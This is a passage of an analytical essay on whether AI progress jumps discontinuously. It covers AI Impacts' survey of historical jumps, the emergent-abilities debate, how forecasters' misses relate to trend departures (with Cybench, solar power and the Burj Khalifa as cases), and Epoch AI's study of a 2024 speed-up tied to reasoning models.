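|---|---|---|
| All discontinuities | 88, in 20 trends | 39, in 15 trends |
| Robust discontinuities | 20, in 16 trends | 14, in 12 trends |

About a third of the trends had at least one large, robust discontinuity. On average, these made up 1.4% of the new data points in a trend and 14% of its total progress. They occurred about once per thousand years of a trend, but some trends include long periods with poor data, so the yearly rate is hard to apply to a modern technology.

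These figures are at best an upper bound for technology in general, because AI Impacts went looking for jumps. It collected around 90 suggestions from friends, readers and people on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty for more, and searched Google Images for abrupt graphs. It then chose metrics partly because they seemed likely to contain a discontinuity. AI Impacts also studied some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside that period, which is a smaller bias in the other direction.

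Jumps were also much more common in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in trends that came closer to measuring how well a product did its job. Of the 16 single-feature trends, 13 had a discontinuity of at least ten years and 11 had one of at least 100. Of the six others, two had a discontinuity of at least ten years and none had one of at least 100. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests this may be because people search hard for improvements in what they care about most, and there are plenty of small ones to find. Six trends are too few to prove much, but if the pattern holds, we should expect more jumps on narrow AI benchmarks than in the overall usefulness of AI.

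### Percentage points and log-odds

Suppose the best score on a benchmark goes from 20% to 80% in a year. Whether this was abrupt depends on the unit. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a score of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, and 80% means 4 to 1. The odds have therefore gone up 16 times. If they rise 16 times every year, the scores over four years might be:

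| Year | Score | Odds | Log-odds | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 1 to 64 | −4.16 | – | – |
| 2 | 20% | 1 to 4 | −1.39 | 18.5 | 2.77 |
| 3 | 80% | 4 to 1 | +1.39 | 60 | 2.77 |
| 4 | 98.5% | 64 to 1 | +4.16 | 18.5 | 2.77 |

AI Impacts' formula gives a discontinuity of about 2.2 years in year 3 when progress is measured in percentage points, but zero when it is measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), because every step is then the same size.

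The ECI in effect uses log-odds, because its formula makes the log-odds of a model's score on a benchmark rise linearly with capability. This is a modelling assumption, and percentage points can still be the right unit. A company that can only use a system that succeeds four times in five has good reason to care most about year 3. Choosing the unit after seeing the result is a problem, because most results near the middle of a benchmark's range will look like a jump in one unit and ordinary progress in the other. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* advises readers to check the units before treating a gain in score as an amount of progress.

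### Emergent abilities

Researchers have argued for years about whether large language models gain abilities suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. They plotted scores against training computation and found dozens of examples. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems across several orders of magnitude of training computation, until the score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

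Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when shown one example on Word in Context, a test of whether a model understands how a word is used. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with a broadly similar design and far more computing power.

The next year, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps came from the scoring. A model writes its answer in tokens, which are short pieces of text. If it gets each token right with probability p, and the answer counts only if all L tokens are right, then

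accuracy ≈ p^L

For a five-token answer, raising p, the chance of getting each token right, from 50% to 90% in steps of ten points gives accuracies of about 3%, 8%, 17%, 33% and 59%. The model improves steadily at each token, but the score rises slowly at first and then quickly. Multiple-choice tests can have a similar effect, because a model gets no credit until it assigns the right option a higher probability than any other.

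Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic answers by how many tokens were wrong, and the sharp rises in performance became smooth. They also gave the models more test questions and found that the smaller ones answered correctly more often than chance, but too rarely for a short test to detect. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. The GPT-3 family they tested had only four sizes, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next. With a gap that wide, even a gradual rise can look abrupt.

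Wei and colleagues had already raised much of this. They noted that exact-match scoring could hide gradual gains, and that the models' prediction error improved even while their scores were near chance. But they thought scoring was an incomplete explanation, because some of the sharp rises were on classification tasks, where an answer can't be partly right.

Later work supports part of each side's case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice benchmarks with continuous measures, including the probability a model gave to the correct answer. Performance still rose sharply once the model's training error fell below a certain level. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for jumps in BIG-Bench. That statistic compares the total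 gain with the typical step between neighbouring models. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% give a value of 8.5, below the cut-off, even though the last step is 70 points.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of 46 individual tasks. As models grew, scores on the other 28 fell, rose and fell, varied erratically, showed no trend or jumped suddenly, depending on the task.

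Chance is another cause of apparent jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models of various sizes. Models of the same size differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training data. The researchers trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed, with few in between. A continuous error measure showed the same split, so the scoring rule hadn't created it. The share of models that succeeded generally rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one model of each size would probably have seen a sudden jump, at a size that depended partly on luck.

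The odds themselves changed abruptly at one point, the minimum size a model needed to succeed at all. Some models succeeded as soon as they reached that size, but models had to be much larger before most runs succeeded.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proposes that a claim of emergence is stronger if the jump survives a change of metric, test questions and prompt, and if researchers can find a mechanism behind it. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies a mechanism for some simple abilities. The researchers followed small language models through training, with ten runs at each of five sizes. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence. The probability it gave to the right token stayed very low, then leapt between two neighbouring snapshots, at a different point in each run. At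 the same moment, attention heads, the parts of the model that select which earlier text to use, began to pick out the relevant tokens. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns into the earlier snapshot, it could do most of the task.

These jumps are real, but each is in a single, narrow skill. A benchmark with a thousand questions may depend on hundreds of such skills, and if models acquire them at different times, the total score will rise smoothly. The total would jump only if models acquired many of them at once, perhaps because those skills all depended on the same prerequisite. There is some evidence of this in very small models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures of the models' output, including word length and vocabulary.

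Continuous measures have also made some abilities easier to predict. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a method called PassUntil, which can measure very low success rates and use small models to predict how likely a larger one is to solve a given problem. Someone who tracks the right continuous measure may therefore be able to foresee a jump in a benchmark score.

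### Calendar time and computing power

The graphs in the emergent-abilities dispute have computing power or model size on the horizontal axis, while AI Impacts' graphs have dates. A jump on one kind of graph may not appear on the other. For example, OpenAI reported results for GPT-3 models of many sizes in a single 2020 paper, so a sharp rise between two of those models does not by itself show how fast AI progressed from year to year.

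Suppose an ability goes from absent to complete as training computation grows tenfold. The rise looks steep when plotted against computation, but it takes about two years if companies increase computation by 10% a month.

Progress can also jump when plotted against time but not when plotted against computing power. Suppose an index gains 5 points for every tenfold increase in computation, and computation normally grows tenfold every two years. The index then rises 2.5 points a year. If a company releases a new model one year after its previous one and uses 100 times as much computation, it gains 10 points. That is four years of progress in one year, so the discontinuity is three years. On a graph against computing power, the new model is exactly on the trend line. A better training method that gained 10 points without any extra computation would be a jump on both graphs, equivalent to a 100-fold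 increase in computation on the second.

Spending contributed a good deal to some of the historical jumps. The Great Eastern was innovative, but AI Impacts thinks poor financial judgement may also explain its size. The ship failed commercially, and nobody built a longer one for 41 years. Nuclear weapons required both a new idea and a lot of money. According to AI Impacts, even physicists didn't generally think they were possible a few years before their first use, and once governments took the possibility seriously, developing them seemed worth a significant fraction of GDP.

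The cause of a jump affects how much warning people get. A hundredfold increase in computation requires chips, buildings and electricity, which outsiders can often see in advance. By contrast, a new training method may be known only to the few people working on it.

### Jumps of less than ten years

A ten-year threshold seems far too high for AI, and on some benchmarks it is impossible to reach. If the best score is 40% and has been rising by 20 points a year, even a perfect score next year would be only two years early. Composite indexes have no such ceiling, but on an index that rises 10 points a year, a ten-year discontinuity would need an extra 100 points at once, which is five times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on the ECI. A 10-point jump, equal to one year of progress, could still matter a great deal to anyone counting on another year to prepare.

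However, the threshold isn't part of the formula. AI Impacts chose it for a survey that included pyramids and sailing ships, and on its own page about AGI it calls the five-year jump in chess a discontinuity. For AI, the size of a jump can be given in months, such as 18 months for the level jump in the invented index. For a time horizon, the size is the number of doublings multiplied by the usual doubling time, minus the months elapsed. If the horizon normally doubles every six months and then quadruples in four, it reaches that level eight months early.

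Timing and measurement error matter more when jumps are small. If a company finishes a model in January and releases it in May, researchers who use the release date will underestimate the jump by four months. METR's range for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, covers about 3.6 doublings. At one doubling every six months, that is nearly 22 months of progress, so an eight-month jump would be well within the margin of error.

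## Why a surprised forecaster says little about the curve

Measuring a jump takes an earlier series of results, a trend fitted to that series and some idea of the measurement error. Noticing that a result surprised forecasters takes much less work, so it is tempting to use their surprise as a substitute. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Forecasters predicted a lower result than the one that occurred.
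2. Their forecast was what the earlier data implied.
3. So the result was above what the earlier data implied.
4. Any result above what the earlier data implied is a discontinuity.
5. So progress was discontinuous.

Premise 1 is usually easy to check, though a result above a group's median may still be inside most members' ranges. The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which people who argue this way seldom state. Premise 2 is true of forecasters who extend the trend, but not of those who expect the trend to bend, start from an old score or never look at the trend. Premise 4 is false as stated, because a noisy test or smooth acceleration can also put a result above the old trend. So the argument can establish at most a trend departure, and only if premise 2 is true.

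### Splitting the miss in two

The importance of premise 2 is easiest to see in the arithmetic:

result − forecast = (result − extended trend) + (extended trend − forecast)

The left-hand side is the forecast miss. The first bracket is the trend departure. The second is the *forecast shortfall*, or how far the forecast was below the trend line.

Only the trend departure depends on what happened. The forecast and the extended trend both exist before the result does, so anyone could have calculated the shortfall between them on the day of the forecast. The shortfall therefore can't be evidence of how the curve turned out, though we may learn a lot about the forecaster from it.

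For quantities that grow exponentially, ratios are more natural than differences. The ratio of the result to the forecast equals the ratio of the result to the extended trend, multiplied by the ratio of the extended trend to the forecast. If a quantity doubles every 7 months, as it always has, and a forecaster assumes that it doubles every 12, the result matches the extended trend, and the whole gap between result and forecast comes from the forecaster's assumption.

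| Months since forecast | Actual growth | Forecast growth | Result ÷ forecast | Result ÷ extended trend | Months ahead of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.3-fold | 2-fold | 1.6 | 1 | 9 |
| 24 | 10.8-fold | 4-fold | 2.7 | 1 | 17 |
| 36 | 35.3-fold | 8-fold | 4.4 | 1 | 26 |

After three years the quantity has grown about 35-fold against a forecast of 8-fold, reaching a level the forecaster didn't expect for another 26 months. Yet it has never departed from its trend. The misses get bigger every year only because the error in the doubling time compounds, though an observer could easily conclude from them that growth is speeding up.

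### What surprise is worth as evidence

A forecaster's surprise could still be a useful clue that progress jumped. How useful depends on how often the forecaster would have been surprised without a jump. By Bayes' rule, the new odds of a jump are the earlier odds multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the chance of surprise if progress jumped divided by the chance of surprise if it didn't.

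The numbers below are illustrative and start from a 10% chance of a jump in a given year, before any news of a surprise.

| Forecaster | Chance of surprise after a jump | Chance of surprise without a jump | Likelihood ratio | New chance of a jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually forecasts too low | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% |
| Extends the trend | 90% | 10% | 9 | 50% |

A jump would almost certainly surprise both forecasters. But steady growth also surprises the one who habitually forecasts too low more often than not, so that person's surprise barely changes the odds that a jump occurred.

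We learn more when the habitually low forecaster is *not* surprised. With these numbers, that happens 10% of the time after a jump and 40% of the time without one, so the chance of a jump falls from 10% to about 3%.

Adding forecasters strengthens the evidence less than one might hope. If ten forecasters each had a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and their errors were independent, their combined surprise would multiply the odds by about 58. But forecasters read the same news, use the same reference scores and often answer the same survey. If all ten forecast too low for a shared reason, the group's likelihood ratio may be barely higher than one forecaster's. This is a reason not to give too much weight to the size of a survey such as AI Digest's, which had 421 respondents.

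Everything here depends on the 60% figure. If people rarely missed steady growth, their surprise would be good evidence of a jump.

### Why people miss steady growth

People are bad at extending exponential growth by intuition. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of exponential growth*, asked people to continue exponentially growing series shown as numbers or graphs. It was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the right value. If something doubles every 7 months, a tenth of the right value is its value 23 months earlier. People underestimated more when growth was faster, and neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience with growing quantities helped. Three years later, Wagenaar and Timmers found that showing people more data points didn't help either.

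Later studies found the same bias outside the laboratory. In *Exponential-Growth Bias and Life-Cycle Consumption* (2016), Levy and Tasoff paid a representative sample of Americans for accurate answers to questions about compound growth, and estimated that about a third ignored compounding entirely. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast found that Americans thought the coronavirus was spreading roughly linearly. In their experiments, unlike those of 1975, telling people to avoid the mistake improved their estimates.

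These experiments apply to some AI forecasts better than others. The participants were mostly ordinary people making quick judgements, whereas a professional forecaster can use a spreadsheet. The bias also concerns quantities that can keep multiplying, such as revenue or the time horizon. A benchmark score may grow almost exponentially while it is low, but not for long, because it cannot exceed 100%. So the bias might have contributed to the forecasts for MATH when the record was 6.9%, but hardly to forecasts about a benchmark where the record was already 70%.

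A forecaster who knows exactly how fast something grows can still forecast too low by starting from an old figure. If a quantity doubles every 7 months, a starting value four months out of date lowers the whole forecast by about a third. The revenue question in the AI Digest survey had this problem, since its four-month-old figure for OpenAI made the starting total about 27% too low.

Some forecasters also expect a trend to slow, perhaps because the remaining questions on a test look much harder than the ones models have already solved. If the trend continues instead, they will be surprised even though nothing unusual happened.

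### The Cybench forecasts for 2025

Cybench, the set of cybersecurity competition tasks in the AI Digest survey, produced the survey's largest miss on a benchmark. The record was 35% at the start, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 62%, and the result was 82%. If T is the value that the earlier trend gave for the end of 2025, then

20 points = (82 − T) + (T − 62)

If T was 62, the whole miss was a departure from the trend. If T was 82, progress stayed on trend and the whole miss was the forecast's shortfall from it. The headline "forecasters underestimated AI by 20 points" fits both cases equally well.

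The respondents' reasons help somewhat in choosing between them. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations respondents gave and identified two likely causes of the miss. Some respondents wrote about how hard the tasks seemed instead of extrapolating from earlier scores. Others thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores, because a model that does well on Cybench might also be good at cyberattacks and would attract scrutiny.

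Neither reason involves a break in the curve, and the one about reporting doesn't concern what models can do. A respondent might have correctly expected models to reach 80% by December and still have predicted a best *published* score of 60%, because they misjudged what companies would publish.

This makes a large shortfall likely, but it doesn't rule out a trend departure as well. In log-odds, the median forecast implied a gain of about 1.1 over the year, and the record gained about 2.1. Measured this way, the Cybench record was above its trend only if it had previously been rising by less than 2.1 a year. We can't tell whether it had from the forecasters' mistakes. Epoch AI also presents its diagnosis as a guess, and most respondents gave no reasons.

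Many respondents were not greatly surprised by the Cybench score of 82%. Of the 130 valid 80% ranges they gave for it, 70% contained the true value, which is somewhat too few for well-calibrated forecasters.

The same survey shows why forecast errors are a poor guide to the shape of the curve. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the median forecast was 7 points too high. Some respondents had argued that companies were optimising their models for this benchmark, and others that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-shaped curve. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and suggests that the lower result may have been due to chance. If the 20-point miss were evidence of a leap in cybersecurity, the 7-point miss would be evidence of a slump in software engineering, yet the record score rose that year.

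### Solar power: large misses without a jump

Official projections of solar power have been too low for many years, although solar power has grown quite steadily. Voronoi's *Global Solar PV Capacity Was 12× a 2010 IEA Projection for 2025* (2026) compares the world's actual solar capacity with a scenario published in 2010 by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy.

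| End of year | IEA's 2010 scenario | Actual capacity | Actual ÷ scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 57 GW | 222 GW | 3.9 |
| 2020 | 110 GW | 710 GW | 6.5 |
| 2025 | 197 GW | 2,383 GW | 12.1 |

The last column rises much as it did in the invented example of a forecaster with the wrong doubling time. By the end of 2017, capacity had already passed the scenario's figure for 2030. Yet capacity grew 3.2-fold from 2015 to 2020 and 3.4-fold in the next five years. Someone who assumed in 2020 that capacity would grow 3.2-fold again would have predicted about 2,270 GW for 2025, only 5% too low.

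Solar power's growth had slowed compared with its longer history. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, calculate that the energy supplied by solar panels grew by an average of 44% a year over three decades. If capacity had grown at that rate from 2015, it would have reached about 8,500 GW by 2025. Actual capacity was about 70% lower, a gap far too large to be explained by the difference between energy and capacity. Yet it was 12 times as high as in the IEA's scenario. An observer who judged the curve by the IEA's errors would have wrongly concluded that growth had sped up.

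Extending the long-run trend was a poor way to forecast solar power too. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) calculated that solar would supply 20% of the world's energy in 2027 if its historical growth continued, but stressed that this was only an extrapolation. Solar supplied about 6% of the world's electricity in 2024, according to The Economist's *The exponential growth of solar power will change the world*, and electricity is only part of the energy the world uses.

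The IEA's figures were low because of how it built its scenarios. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes a well-known graph of them by Auke Hoekstra. Each year the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest installations, then projected that annual installations would stay about level, so total capacity would grow in roughly a straight line. The scenario assumed roughly constant government policies, and Koomey infers that the IEA treated policy as the main or only cause of growth. But the cost of solar panels has historically fallen by 20–25% each time cumulative production doubles, so even level installations would have kept making them cheaper.

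Way and colleagues examined other models, used to study climate policy, many of which set a minimum cost for solar power or a maximum speed at which countries can build it. Actual costs repeatedly fell below these minimums. Across 2,905 scenarios, the models projected that the cost of solar installations would fall by an average of 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, and by less than 6% a year in every scenario. It actually fell by 15% a year. A forecast made in 2010 from the historical link between cost and cumulative production was far more accurate.

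The modellers call these figures projections, and a scenario with fixed policies isn't a prediction that policies will stay fixed. That makes its errors even weaker evidence about the curve, because nobody was trying to extend the curve. Official forecasts in the United States have had a similar problem. The Breakthrough Institute's *Solar Power* reviewed the Energy Information Administration's forecasts back to 1979 and found that they had swung from optimism to strong pessimism and recently back to optimism.

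The steady growth may be ending. *Global Solar Market Hits Record 664 GW in 2025* (Kizhakedath, 2026) reports that the industry expected annual installations to fall in 2026 for the first time in over two decades. Total capacity would still rise, but more slowly. In November 2026, *Chart of the Day* (Hannam, 2026) discussed a new book on the IEA's consistent underestimates, so the agency still has a reputation for forecasting too low after several rounds of correction.

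### The Burj Khalifa: a jump that people expected

The Burj Khalifa in Dubai is the opposite case. It was 828 metres tall when it opened in January 2010, and the previous tallest building, Taipei 101, was 509. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* calculates that it was 90 years ahead of the trend for buildings. It was only about 32 to 35 years ahead among all freestanding structures, because the CN Tower in Toronto, which doesn't count as a building, was already 553 metres tall.

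But its height was no surprise to anyone who followed the building trade. The developer, Emaar Properties, approached the architect Adrian Smith in spring 2002 because it wanted the world's tallest building, according to The National (2022). It announced the project in February 2003, according to the timeline in e-architect's *Burj Dubai Skyscraper Building Design*. In December 2004, Emaar Properties' *US$8 billion Burj Dubai District set to become the Middle East's finest* (2004) stated that the tower would become the world's tallest structure. A week later, FacilitiesNet's *Construction to Begin on World's Tallest Building and Largest Mall* gave its planned height as 800 metres, with foundations deep enough to support extra storeys if a rival appeared.

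The 90-year figure implies that the record for buildings had been rising by about 3.3 metres a year. Extending that from Taipei 101 gives about 529 metres for 2010. For someone who believed the 2004 announcement, the split is

28 m = (828 − 529) + (529 − 800) = 299 m − 271 m

The tower's height departed from the trend by almost 300 metres but missed the forecast by 28 metres. The two brackets nearly cancelled because the forecaster knew about the jump in advance. Such a forecaster's main error would have been the date, since the tower was due in November 2008 and opened more than a year late.

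The jump came from a contested design choice. According to The National, some members of the design team wanted to stay below 550 metres, which would still have beaten the record. They lost the argument after news that another architect, I. M. Pei, was proposing something much taller. By the same calculation, a 550-metre tower in 2010 would have been about six years ahead of the trend, too little for AI Impacts to count as a discontinuity.

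A forecaster at an AI company may be like someone who has read Emaar's press release. If the company is about to release a model trained with ten times the usual computation, the forecaster may correctly predict a jump, and their lack of surprise would not be evidence that progress was smooth.

### Milestones with no earlier series

Unlike the earlier cases, some of the most surprising AI results of 2026 had no trend to extend. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. Many other results in computer science depended on this assumption. The computer scientist Lance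 Fortnow described the refutation and the simpler proofs that soon followed in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). In November, AI helped find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

These results surprised nearly everyone, including AI researchers, whose median forecast for AI solving a problem of this class had been about 2054. But there is no past trend to extrapolate and compare with the results. AI Impacts doesn't measure a discontinuity without at least two earlier data points, and each of these problems was recorded only as unsolved until the year it was solved. The record would look the same whether the solver's ability grew gradually or suddenly.

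Suppose one could rate the hardest mathematics that AI can do, and the rating rose by one point a year. AI would solve a famous problem with a difficulty of 10 in the tenth year. If the rating instead reached 6 after six years and jumped to 10 in the seventh, AI would solve the problem three years earlier. The record of that one problem can't distinguish steady progress from a jump, because both produce only failures until the problem is solved, and nobody knows in advance which year steady progress would have solved it. The surprise does show that researchers misjudged how good AI was at mathematics, how fast it was improving, or how hard the problem was, all of which bear on timelines.

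Official risk ratings have the same drawback. The median respondent to the AI Digest survey gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high" in 2025, which it did. The scale has only four levels, so a model can become steadily more dangerous for a long time without changing its rating, until a small further increase in danger moves it up a level.

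When a series has no long record, researchers can try to borrow a trend from a related one. AI Impacts had no long record of ship sizes in general, so for the Great Eastern, the giant passenger ship of 1858, it used the trend in the Royal Navy's largest ships. Three years before the Great Eastern, the largest ship in the world was only about 4% bigger than the navy's largest, so the general trend couldn't have been much steeper than the naval one.

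For mathematics, the obvious related benchmark is FrontierMath. Its best score rose by 22 percentage points in 2025, on Epoch AI's measurements, and by about 53 more by September 2026. That is better evidence of faster progress than any amount of surprise about the Riemann hypothesis. But the series is short, and percentage points exaggerate gains near the middle of the scale. FrontierMath problems also have known answers that a computer can check, so even a smooth rise in scores would not show whether the ability to find new proofs had jumped.

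A count of the famous problems AI has solved would also form a series, but a poor one so far. The count was zero for decades, so there is no earlier rate to compare with. AI companies also choose which problems to attempt and have little reason to announce failures. The count may be more useful in a few years, especially if mathematicians agree on a list of open problems beforehand and someone tests every new model on the whole list.

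### When surprise is good evidence

Surprise is informative about the curve when the forecaster extended the trend, because the forecast shortfall is then zero and the miss equals the trend departure. In the illustration above, this case has a likelihood ratio of 9.

AI revenue in 2025 comes closer to this than Cybench does. Epoch AI found that many respondents seemed to be extrapolating growth of two to three times a year. From the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion, threefold growth would have given $19.2 billion. The median forecast was $16 billion and the result was $30.4 billion, so

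$14.4 billion = ($30.4 billion − $19.2 billion) + ($19.2 billion − $16 billion)

On this reading, $11.2 billion of the miss was a departure from the trend. But this is the trend as respondents perceived it, and many of their explanations were too vague to show which figures they had used. If revenue was already growing faster than threefold before 2025, the departure was smaller. Checking this would require the earlier revenue figures, which would make the forecasts unnecessary.

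Repeated misses in one direction are harder to dismiss than a single miss, but whether they indicate acceleration again depends on the forecasters' method. Suppose a forecaster updates the starting value every year but always assumes a 12-month doubling time. If the real doubling time stays at 7 months, every yearly forecast will be too low by the same factor of 1.6. The IEA's forecasts were too low for years in much this way. If the factor grew from one yearly forecast to the next, that would be a sign of acceleration.

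With a forecaster who always extends the latest trend, the pattern of misses can even show what shape the curve has. Suppose the forecaster predicts that each year's gain will equal the previous year's, and take the three invented indexes from the discussion of level jumps and slope changes, which all stood at 130 in year 3. The misses in index points are then:

| Year | Level jump | Slope change | Smooth acceleration |
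|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +15 | +10 | +3 |
| 5 | −15 | 0 | +3 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | +3 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | +3 |

After a level jump, the forecaster expects another and overestimates the next year's value. After a slope change, the forecaster learns the new rate from a single miss. Only smooth acceleration keeps producing misses in the same direction, and they are small. So a long run of underestimates by someone who actually extends the trend is evidence against a one-off jump. In practice, a three-point miss would often be indistinguishable from measurement error, and the pattern might take many years to recognise.

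FrontierMath results roughly fit the first column, since forecasts made after o3's sudden jump were slightly too high. An Epoch AI researcher who had expected a score well above 50% by the end of 2025 later listed giving o3 too much weight as one of two likely mistakes.

A fair objection to using the extended trend as the standard is that someone who already knows the result can nearly always find a curve that passes through it, as the hyperbola for the navy's ships did, and then claim that nothing unusual happened. They can just as easily choose a trend that makes the result look like a departure. The 2025 solar result was 5% above the trend based on growth from 2015 to 2020 and about 70% below the trend based on the 30-year average, and both are reasonable choices.

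The remedy is to choose the series, starting date, type of curve and unit before the result comes in. A trend chosen this way is itself a forecast, but it doesn't depend on anyone's judgment about data shortages or what companies will publish. Applying the same rule to earlier years also shows how large its errors usually are. A 15-point miss is strong evidence of a departure from the trend if the rule was within 4 points in each of the last ten years, but it is little evidence if the rule has often missed by that much.

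A human forecaster's surprise is better evidence about the curve if the forecaster started from an up-to-date score on the same test, extended the earlier data by a stated method, and had rarely missed by so much before. Even then, one miss can't show whether the curve jumped, changed slope or had been accelerating all along. Distinguishing these requires checking whether the same method's forecasts for the next few results are too high, about right or too low again.

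## Whether the trend changed in 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first *reasoning models*, which are language models that work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. AI companies train them largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Their release is the obvious candidate for a recent break from the earlier trend in AI progress.

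### The breakpoint in April 2024

Epoch AI looked for a change in the ECI's trend using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. The analysis used only the 17 points that mark a new record. The researchers fitted two straight lines that had to meet, tried 5,000 possible meeting dates, and kept the date that gave the smallest errors, which was 8 April 2024. Before that date, the record rose by 8.3 points a year, and afterwards it rose by 15.5 points a year, an increase of 85% that Epoch AI's headline rounds to 90%. A similar analysis of METR's time horizon gave a 40% speed-up from October 2024.

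Two lines always fit the data at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared them using criteria that penalise extra parameters, and two lines still scored better. The stricter criterion gave a Bayes factor of 5.7, which would raise a 10% prior probability of a break to about 39%. The size and date of the break are less certain. Epoch AI's 90% ranges are 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the new rate to the old, and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

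That whole range is before the first reasoning model came out, but reasoning models could still explain the speed-up. The method can't represent a jump, because the two lines have to meet. If the record jumps and then rises faster, the best-fitting pair of joined lines will steepen before the jump. When Epoch AI later fitted separate lines to reasoning models and other models, the lines crossed in about February 2024, seven months before there were any reasoning models. So a breakpoint in April is roughly what a jump in September would produce.

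### Eight curves and four measures

The breakpoint analysis compared a bent line with a straight one, but not with a smooth curve. Epoch AI made that comparison in its April 2026 study, which fitted eight curves to four measures of AI capability.

| Curve | Form |
|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models and another for the rest |
| Piecewise line | One line, or a line with a single break, whichever scores better |
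| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) |

The first two measures were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. Epoch AI built the other two with a method much like the ECI's, but used results on individual questions. One combined several mathematics benchmarks, and the other used WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

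Epoch AI tested how well the curves could forecast. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and compared the predictions with all the later results. It then added one more observation, fitted the curves again, and repeated this until the data ran out, a method called expanding-window cross-validation. Under this method, fitting past results closely helps a curve only if it also improves the predictions. Before comparing the curves, Epoch AI chose the typical error over the following six months as its main test.

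To test how easily the top-ranked curve could change, the paper also reran the comparison after dropping single observations or a tenth of the data at a time. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these reruns was counted among the best. The main conclusions held for four ways of preparing the data, including one that filled in the days between records so that frequent releases wouldn't look like fast progress.

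The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all gave strong evidence that progress had sped up rather than followed a single straight line. Across the three, using separate lines for reasoning models and other models did best. Reasoning models started above the line for other models, and their own line was two to three times as steep, so this was both a level jump and a slope change. On WeirdML V2, the single straight line did best.

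However, Epoch AI separated reasoning models from other models with hindsight. It chose its eight curves after everyone knew that reasoning models had done well, and cross-validation can't correct for that. Nobody could have drawn a trend line for reasoning models in early 2024.

### A break or a bend

Several of the other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the reasoning split, so the study is much stronger evidence of a speedup than of an abrupt one. A six-month test can barely distinguish the possibilities. Suppose an index is rising by 14 points a year. If it continues in a straight line, it gains 7 points in the next six months. If the yearly rate itself rises by 4 points every year, the index gains 7.5. The two forecasts differ by 8 points after two years, but testing them over that period requires two more years of data.

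Half a point is also far smaller than the measurement error. Epoch AI's 90% range for o1-mini runs from 133.0 to 138.0.

An abrupt change in the trend's slope should be easiest to see at the point where it happens, but there is little data there. In Epoch AI's September 2026 update, which starts in 2023, only five record-setting models came before o1-mini. The label "reasoning model" also covers several changes made within a few months of each other. Companies used more reinforcement learning, and models used more computing power on each answer and began writing out their reasoning. If each of these changes spread gradually, progress could have sped up gradually too, rather than on a particular day.

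### The size of the jump

If there was a jump, the same update implies that it was about 4.7 points, or nine months of progress at the earlier rate. The trend line for non-reasoning models, which rises by 6.4 points a year, had reached about 132.6 on 12 September 2024, when o1-mini and o1-preview came out. The line for reasoning models started that day at 137.3.

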